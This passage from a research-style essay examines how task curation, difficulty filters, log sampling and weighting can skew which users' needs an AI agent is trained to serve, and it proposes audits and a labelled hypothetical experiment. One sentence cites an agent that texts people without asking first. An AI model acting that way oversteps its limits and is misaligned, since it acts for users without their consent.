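*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes a fairer test of breadth, because it kept the number of tasks fixed at 10,000. Its developers ranked sources of tasks by how well agents trained on them performed, then compared the best source with equal mixtures of the best two, four, eight and so on. Mixing four to eight sources worked best. Agents trained on the top source alone did well mainly on SWE-Bench. Choosing tasks by what works best in one field can therefore make an agent less capable in others, even when all the tasks in the pool are technical.

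### Difficulty filters can help one domain and hurt another

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes cutting a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million of the hardest high-quality ones, and seeking diversity only among tasks that met both standards. An experiment in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) shows how such filtering can affect performance in subjects outside the pool. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems for 200 steps, using either all the problems or mainly the harder ones.

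| Test | All problems | Mainly harder problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 52.1% | 58.4% | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 15.8% | 21.7% | +5.9 |
| HumanEval (fairly easy programming) | 82.3% | 73.1% | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 11.1% | 10.7% | −0.4 |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 56.5% | 53.5% | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (harder questions about tables) | 32.0% | 35.5% | +3.5 |

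Someone who wanted help with simple programs would be worse served after the filtering, even though the filter was never applied to programming tasks. A developer who looked only at the mathematics scores would miss this and conclude that the filter worked. The filter also removed problems with suspect answers, so difficulty alone may not explain the changes. The problems were questions with short answers, not agent tasks, but the easier everyday requests that a difficulty filter removes could be similarly valuable for agents.

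The same researchers trained models on 3,000 problems from each of six domains, separately and together. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they were trained on other domains. They got better at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables mainly when they were trained on those tasks directly. The researchers suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science before this stage, so almost any further training brought that knowledge out. If so, transfer helps least with the needs that earlier training neglected, and a curator's omissions would matter most for those needs.

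Training on all six domains together worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixture contained as many problems from each domain as the separate sets did, so it was six times as large as each of them. The result shows that adding problems from other domains need not reduce performance in a domain, but it does not show that performance would hold up with fewer problems from that domain.

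The best level of difficulty may also differ between domains. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes training a model on tasks with pass rates of 10–30%, 20–50% or 40–60%. The middle band gave the best results on general questions and creative writing, while the easiest gave the best results on legal work. The difference on legal work was only 1.6 points, and the hardest band contained fewer than half as many tasks as the others, so this is weak evidence for setting a separate cut-off for each domain.

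*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports a better-matched experiment on coding alone, with four pools of 951 tasks each. One pool was a random sample of unfiltered tasks, and the other three came from all or half of a chosen difficulty range. Filtering helped by supplying more tasks with a usable training signal. But average coding performance can improve while performance elsewhere declines, as the mathematics experiment showed.

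In 25 training runs on mathematics problems, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* found that changing the definition of difficulty used to select tasks did not necessarily change average accuracy much. The tests were all mathematical, so they could not show whether one definition would have favoured some users' needs over others'.

### The experiment nobody here has run

None of these studies trains matched agents on different curators' selections and then tests them on different groups of users. Hua and Lian changed the curator but not the training, while Seshadri and colleagues used the same agent throughout and changed only the user. Xiao and colleagues came closest by training one model on four datasets, but the datasets differed in size and quality, and the study included no users.

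The missing experiment could start with a large pool of real requests from programmers, office staff and people who arrange care for relatives. Before any curator sees the pool, the researchers would set aside 400 requests from each group for the final test, including vague requests and others that are hard to grade automatically. They would turn as many of the remaining requests as possible into working tasks, with graders they had already checked. Curators would then affect only which of these tasks the agents practise.

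Six engineers and six people who care for a relative would each choose 2,000 tasks, working alone from the same written instructions. One curator of each kind would not be enough, because a difference between two people may come from their individual traits rather than the groups they belong to, as Wells and Windschitl pointed out about comparing one man with one woman. Random draws of 2,000 tasks would serve as a baseline.

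The researchers would train copies of the same model on each selection, with the same method and amount of computing, and repeat each training run three times. Without repeats, they could mistake chance for a curator's influence. In the shelf-life task in WorkWorlds, for example, identical files produced a difference of 13.3 points.

People from each group would then try the agents on the requests set aside for testing, without knowing which agent they were using. They would phrase the requests in their own words and judge whether the result met their need. Everyone would also attempt a common set of tasks, as in Seshadri and colleagues' study, to help separate differences in what people need from differences in how they ask.

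The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Who chose the training tasks | Success on programmers' requests | Success on carers' requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Carers | 66% | 48% | 18 points |
| Nobody (random draw) | 68% | 45% | 23 points |

In this example, having engineers instead of carers choose the training tasks widens the gap by 12 points. If the two groups had chosen very different tasks but their agents had scored the same, skills would have transferred well enough to make the choice unimportant. Even the agents trained on carers' selections do worse on carers' requests, so some of the gap must have another cause, such as harder errands or the model's earlier training.

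The researchers could repeat the training after applying the same difficulty filter to every selection. This would show whether the filter widens the gap, and whether it does so more for some curators' tasks than for others'.

The main obstacle is probably cost. Training three times on each of the 12 human selections would take 36 runs, not counting the random draws or the difficulty filter. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of computing per task, those runs would cost about $170 million. A small open model would be far cheaper to train, but it might transfer skills between kinds of task less well than the large models people use, in which case the results would exaggerate the curators' influence.

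## Sampling practices that could reduce the skew

No experiment has yet followed curators' choices all the way to users, so developers who want to reduce the skew have to rely on evidence from surveys, text filters and agent benchmarks. Sampling practices can change which requests become candidates or which candidates pass filtering, and weighting changes how much each remaining task counts.

### Random draws from usage logs

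A developer with a working product can sample requests at random from its logs. The tasks then start from users' real needs, and every logged request has a known chance of selection. Sampling before merging duplicates also preserves how common each request is. If a few heavy users dominate the log, the developer can instead sample users at random and take one request from each.

The log is still only a sampling frame, and the agent's own failures help to shape it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service whose developers keep retraining it on data from current users. In each round, a group's expected number of users is

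users in the last round × share who stay + new arrivals.

If the share of a group's users who stay each month equals the agent's success rate for that group, the number of users settles at monthly arrivals divided by the failure rate. Suppose 1,000 new programmers and 1,000 new carers try an agent each month, and each month it fails 10% of the programmers and 40% of the carers using it. The agent will eventually have 10,000 programmers and 2,500 carers. A random sample of its users would then contain about four programmers for every carer, even though equal numbers had tried it.

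Retraining on such a sample can widen the gap. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy, but small random differences grew until, after 500 rounds, almost no data came from one of them. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) describes how the disparity can keep growing if developers try to correct it by equalising a measure that isn't what makes people stay. An agent could have equal success rates on graded tasks for carers and other users, and still lose carers because it texts people without asking first.

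Evidence is mixed on whether users stop bringing a need to an agent after it fails them. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found, in posts by users of the agent OpenClaw, that after repeated failures people "kept the agent but asked less of it", so a need can disappear from a log while the user remains. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) found that software developers who used AI tools infrequently gave up sooner after a failure than frequent users did, so logs will tend to over-represent persistent people. But *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that even serious failures did little to change usage among people who felt that AI let them do more. How fast unmet needs drop out of a log probably depends on what else people get from the agent.

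Agents can also add requests to the log. *LLM Biases* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that as people delegate more choices, logs increasingly record what the agent tends to propose. If an agent offers to add a reminder and the user says yes, the log records a calendar request the user might never have made.

Developers may not be able to tell from a log which requests went badly, either. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a conversation that looked productive and got a positive rating, but the participant's note on the outcome showed that it had failed. Participants reported failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up prompts and 12% of those without. Follow-ups are therefore a useful warning sign, but developers still have to ask some users how things turned out.

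Privacy rules remove more requests from the log, probably the more personal ones. Some developers use no customer requests at all. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. Internal analysts wrote the 519 questions in its main benchmark, which contains no user data. This protects users, but the benchmark reflects what analysts think people ask.

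Interviewing people who stopped using the agent, or never started, could reveal some of the needs missing from the sample. Interviews cost far more per request than a database query, and the people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't.

### Sampling from an outside list of work

Stratified sampling can reduce the dependence on current users. The developer divides an outside list of needs into groups and plans how many tasks to collect for each. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), OpenAI's test set of office and professional work, is a well-documented example. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector it takes up to five occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of an occupation's work is digital, for a total of 44 occupations. Total wages favour occupations with many workers as well as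 those with high pay, so this rule is less narrow than ranking work by hourly pay.

At least five experienced professionals in each occupation wrote tasks based on their own past work, producing 1,320 tasks in total and 30 per occupation. Fixing the number of tasks per occupation in advance protects the mix, because if reviewers reject an accountant's task, another accountant's task has to take its place.

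Within an occupation, however, GDPval has the weakness that Yates saw in quota sampling, because the experts choose what to contribute. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten and looked for a record of promotion and management responsibility. The experts had 14 years' experience on average and lived mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Their tasks may reflect a senior accountant's work better than a junior one's. They also supplied the files for each task, so an agent doesn't have to search a whole company's records as an employee might.

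The first version of GDPval leaves out work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. The need for communication alone would exclude the request to move a mother's appointment and tell the carer. The 220 published tasks cover 208 of 1,470 duties in O*NET, or about 14%. Wang and colleagues' figure of 47.8% is higher because they counted broader categories of work.

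Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) point out in *Self-building benchmarks* that O*NET lists only tasks that workers are paid to do. It therefore omits unpaid care and needs such as appealing against a refused benefit, disputing a phone bill or finding a school for a child. Time-use surveys, in which people record how they spend a day, might provide a sampling frame for unpaid work, but they would not show which parts people want to delegate.

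Even a good list can lose most of its tasks in later filtering. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler looked at 2,058 core tasks in management, computing, and business and finance, and found that only 149 (7%) suited an automatically generated exam that used text alone and allowed no tools. Agents with tools can attempt many more, but needs that are hard to grade will still drop out. A developer who starts from an outside list can at least count those needs, including the ones missing from the product's logs because nobody brought them to it.

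Expert-written tasks are expensive. OpenAI paid contributors at least $40 an hour, and tasks went through an average of five human reviews. A small team could afford this for a few dozen tasks, but probably not for a whole training pool.

### Random, diverse or judged selection

Once developers have a frame, they must choose tasks from it. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing a fraction of the tasks in ten agent benchmarks. It used published results to check how closely each agent's success rate on the chosen tasks matched its rate on the full benchmark. The table shows typical results for 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

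| How the tasks were chosen | Error in estimated success rate | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| One from each category in turn | 1.8 points | 29 |
| At random | 3.3 points | 27 |
| Hardest first, by a model's overall rating | 6.6 points | 34 |
| Hardest first, by a model's ratings of five aspects | 25.8 points | 53 |

Judgement was useful for finding failures to fix, but it was much worse than random selection for estimating how often an agent succeeds. Across all ten benchmarks, random selection gave significantly better estimates than any of the six methods based on judged or calculated difficulty.

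The category method grouped tasks by features such as the software project, the length of the description and whether it included an error message. It gave the best estimates on five of the ten benchmarks, but on a set of competitive programming problems its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. In its first round, the method takes one task from each category, whether the category has one task or fifty, and it takes the longest tasks first. Either practice can distort the mix of tasks.

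She and Lin also found that other ways of choosing questions improved little, if at all, on random selection. Choosing 100 of the 519 questions to cover the whole range of difficulty gave an average error of 2.65 points, compared with 2.94 for random selection. Choosing by clusters of similar questions did worse than random selection once the subset reached 200 questions.

These experiments concern tests, but there is similar evidence about training. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two language models on parts of three question-answering datasets. Random selection often matched or beat five methods that favoured difficult examples. To find out why, the researchers sorted each dataset into clusters and compared each selection's mix of clusters with the full dataset's. Models trained on selections that differed more from the full dataset were less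 accurate, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Taking one example from each cluster did about as well as random selection on these fairly narrow datasets, but on a much more varied collection it beat every other method when the selection was small.

*Data-DPO* (2026) compared ways of choosing 10% of a dataset for training a model that handles images and text. Random selection scored 95.3 on the paper's combined measure. Selection by what the model preferred scored 92.3, and adding a quality score raised this only to 93.3. Combining quality with diversity scored 100.2. Judging quality may therefore do little harm, and some good, if something else keeps the selection varied.

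Neither training study used reinforcement learning, where a difficulty filter also serves to remove tasks that provide no training signal. Both also measured diversity within an existing pool, and selecting a tenth of a pool, whether at random or for diversity, cannot add family errands if the pool has none.

### What weighting can restore

If a pool contains some tasks from every group but in the wrong proportions, the developer can give more weight to tasks from underrepresented groups. Eckman and colleagues proposed weighting in 2024 for the people who label training data. They were concerned that the same trait may affect both who volunteers and how they judge. A cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes may be more willing to label photos of possible parking violations, and more likely to see a violation in them. Weighting can correct for this only if the developer has recorded the trait.

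The 2024 paper left the idea untested. In a follow-up, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated a population in which half the people readily call tweets offensive and half do not. The weight for each type of person is

weight = share of the population ÷ share of the sample.

In one simulation, the training set had six labels per tweet from less sensitive people and three from more sensitive people. Duplicating those three labels restored the balance and made the trained model's estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive about as accurate as those of a model trained on balanced data. Duplication hardly changed the yes-or-no classifications. For hate speech, which was rarer, it brought no clear benefit across the full set of tweets. The simulation was also a favourable case, because the researchers knew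 exactly which trait mattered and how common it was.

The same formula also applies to groups of needs. In the invented example of programmers, office staff and people with personal errands, two filters reduced errands from 30% of requests to about 4% of the pool. The table shows what it would take to restore the original shares in a pool of 1,000 tasks.

| | Programmers | Office staff | Personal errands |
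|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Tasks in the pool | 580 | 377 | 43 |
| Weight per task | 0.35 | 1.33 | 6.9 |
| Tasks after weighting | 200 | 500 | 300 |

Weighting makes the pool less informative than its size suggests. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.

The effective sample size here is 1,000² ÷ 2,803, or about 357. An average success rate calculated from the 1,000 weighted tasks would therefore be roughly as precise as one from 357 tasks drawn in the right proportions. Most of the lost precision comes from making 43 errands stand for 300. The formula is only a rough guide for training, but the problem is similar because the agent would practise the same few errands repeatedly.

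Weighting cannot restore variety within a group. For instance, errands in which the agent must ask the user a question would stay as rare among personal errands as the filters left them. If a filter removes a group completely, the formula divides by zero, and no weight can bring it back.

Weights may also lose their effect on neural networks during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights affected image classifiers early in training, but that the effect faded with further training if the model could fit all its examples. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) describes the same pattern in a newer experiment. According to *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), discarding examples from the larger groups can help large models where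 weighting does not. In the original example, this would cut the 690 remaining tasks to 100, because keeping all 30 errands at their proper share leaves room for only 50 office tasks and 20 programming tasks.

In reinforcement learning, weighting also cannot help with errands that the agent fails on every attempt. Ramesh and colleagues' experiment with puzzles suggests that it can help when the agent sometimes succeeds.

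Developers who don't know which group each user belongs to could try Hashimoto and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to examples the model handles badly. In a test with paid participants, minority users were more satisfied with an autocomplete system trained this way. For agents, the method would also give more weight to tasks with broken graders, so developers would need to check the graders carefully first.

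Collecting more tasks for the missing group is usually better than giving a few tasks large weights. In the example, only 1% of personal errands pass both filters, so 300 usable errands require 30,000 candidates. A correctly balanced pool of 1,000 tasks would need about 40,600 candidates, compared with 14,500 for the skewed one. Screening that many is feasible with a cheap model if the developer can find 30,000 errands. The added errands that pass will still lack whatever the filters remove.

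### Several independent curators

A second curator can show how much a selection depends on the first. Both judge the same candidates without seeing each other's answers, and the developer then looks at where they differ. Raw agreement is misleading when most candidates are rejected. If two curators each accept 13% of tasks at random, they will agree 77% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

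kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two curators who each accept 13% of tasks and agree on 90% of them have a kappa of only about 0.56. Kappa was also lower than raw agreement in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026). Pairs of raters checked whether social media posts were relevant and agreed on 95–99% of them, depending on the topic, but kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.85.

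The developer also has to decide what to do when raters disagree. In the same check, 3.3% of posts counted as irrelevant if one rater's approval was enough, and 6.1% if both had to approve. This choice could matter much more for a neglected need. If an engineer would accept 5% of personal errands and a carer would accept 30%, requiring both to approve keeps at most 5% of the errands, while requiring only one keeps at least 30%.

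Adding curators does little to reduce the skew if they share a bias, as the wheat observers at Rothamsted did. Automatic filters can share one too. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied four programs that developers use to keep only English web pages. The programs ranked topics very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.87. All four also gave lower scores to pages from Asia, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length, apparently because foreign names and passages in other languages made the pages seem less English. A developer who compared the programs only with one another could have missed this shared bias.

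Curators should differ in ways that plausibly affect their judgement, such as whether they write software or care for someone. Eckman and colleagues cite two studies in which models made different predictions when trained on labels from different groups, such as women and men. These findings support varying the curators, although the labels were not judgements of agent tasks. Curators with different backgrounds may still make similar choices, so the developer has to measure both their backgrounds and their choices.

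The work doesn't take much time if the curators judge only a sample. Browser Use's staff labelled 900 tasks in twelve hours, and a group of outsiders could label the same 900.

### Auditing the rejected tasks

Developers can audit rejected tasks to find user needs that the filters removed. They sort all candidate tasks by need and report each group's acceptance rate at each filtering step. They also draw a random sample of discarded tasks, mix in some accepted ones, and ask outside users to judge them without knowing which were accepted.

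The best precedent is a study of web pages by Lucy and colleagues. They collected 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves, and applied ten filters that developers use to prepare text for language models. One set of simple rules about length, repetition and common words removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages but only 16% of counsellors'. Another filter favoured pages that resembled those shared on Reddit, which unintentionally favoured people who work with computers. It put 43% of game developers' pages and 34% of software engineers' pages in its top tenth, and 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth.

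The audit also contradicted some of the researchers' expectations. Nearly all the filters kept more pages by individuals, although the researchers had expected them to keep more of the polished writing of organisations. Removal rates had no significant relationship with a country's wealth, while occupations with lower prestige lost slightly more pages. A developer who guessed which groups a filter harms could easily make similar mistakes.

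*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes a similar audit of a filter for image-caption pairs. The filter removed a larger share of some groups that were already scarce in the unfiltered data than of other groups, which the paper calls exclusion amplification. RealSWE's comparison of kept and excluded tasks shows that such a check is practical for agent tasks, although it covered difficulty rather than users' needs.

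Very small audits can be falsely reassuring. *One note in three* (2026) describes a check on software that writes medical notes, which examined why a panel of AI models had dismissed many possible omissions. A pilot of 15 dismissed cases found none that were dismissed because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. In a larger sample of 40, a quarter were dismissed for that reason. The pilot result is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. The auditing model had also voted on the original cases, so it was partly checking its own work, which is another reason to use outside people.

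Sampling about 100 discarded tasks per group would give a margin of error of 10 percentage points or less. In the invented example, the suitability filter rejects 2,850 personal errands and accepts 150. If outside users would have kept 20 of 100 sampled rejects, the filter has wrongly removed about 570 errands, nearly four times as many as it accepted. Judging 300 tasks, enough for three groups, takes ten hours at two minutes each.

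Outside judges may not be allowed to see rejected requests that contain personal data, and removing the data may also remove the reason for the rejection. The judges may also approve tasks that no grader can score, so the developer should ask separately whether the need is real and whether the task is usable. An audit also cannot identify needs that never became candidate tasks.

### Repairing tasks instead of dropping them

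Many rejected tasks express a real need but have a fixable fault. GDPval's reviewers sent tasks back with comments, and the writers revised them until they passed. When reviewers spotted personal information, the writers replaced it with realistic fictional details. Repairing tasks keeps needs that strict filtering would lose, and it makes the most sense for groups with low acceptance rates, whose tasks are harder to replace.

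Repairing a task can make it too tidy. Experts judged that 89% of GDPval's published tasks were about as well specified as real work, but the tasks still explain their full context at the start. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. A developer could keep both a complete version of a repaired task and one closer to what the user wrote, as long as the grader accepts any reasonable reading of the shorter one. The developer could also use the interview protocol for the appointment task to check that a repair hasn't changed the user's need. Interviews and repeated reviews are too expensive for every task, so developers should use the audit to decide where they are needed.

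### A procedure for a small team

Setting aside a test sample and auditing rejections probably offer the best value, because they show whether there is a skew to correct. A team with more time could work in this order:

1. Write down whom the agent should serve, divide their needs into groups, including unpaid ones, and set a target share for each. This is standard practice in surveys, but its benefit for agent training is extrapolated.
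2. Draw candidates at random within each group from logs and outside lists, and ask people directly about needs that both leave out. Researchers have tested random selection on agent benchmarks and in fine-tuning. Combining these sources is extrapolated.
3. Before any filtering, set aside a random sample from each group for the final test, and have users judge the results that a grader cannot score. Benchmark studies support random samples for estimating success. Using them to compare groups of users is a small extrapolation.
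4. Have curators from different backgrounds judge the same few hundred candidates independently, and examine their disagreements before writing rules for a model to apply. Methods for measuring disagreement are well tested, but the effect on the finished agent is not.
5. Record the reason for every rejection, report acceptance rates by group, and have outside users judge about 100 rejected tasks from each. Researchers have tested audits by group on filters for web pages and images. Their use on agent tasks is mostly extrapolated.
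6. Repair tasks from the groups that lose most, and collect more candidates for them. GDPval shows that repair is feasible, but nobody seems to have tested whether it reduces the skew.
7. Use weights only for the gaps that remain, and avoid large ones. Tests on text and image classifiers gave mixed results, and the evidence from reinforcement learning comes from puzzles.
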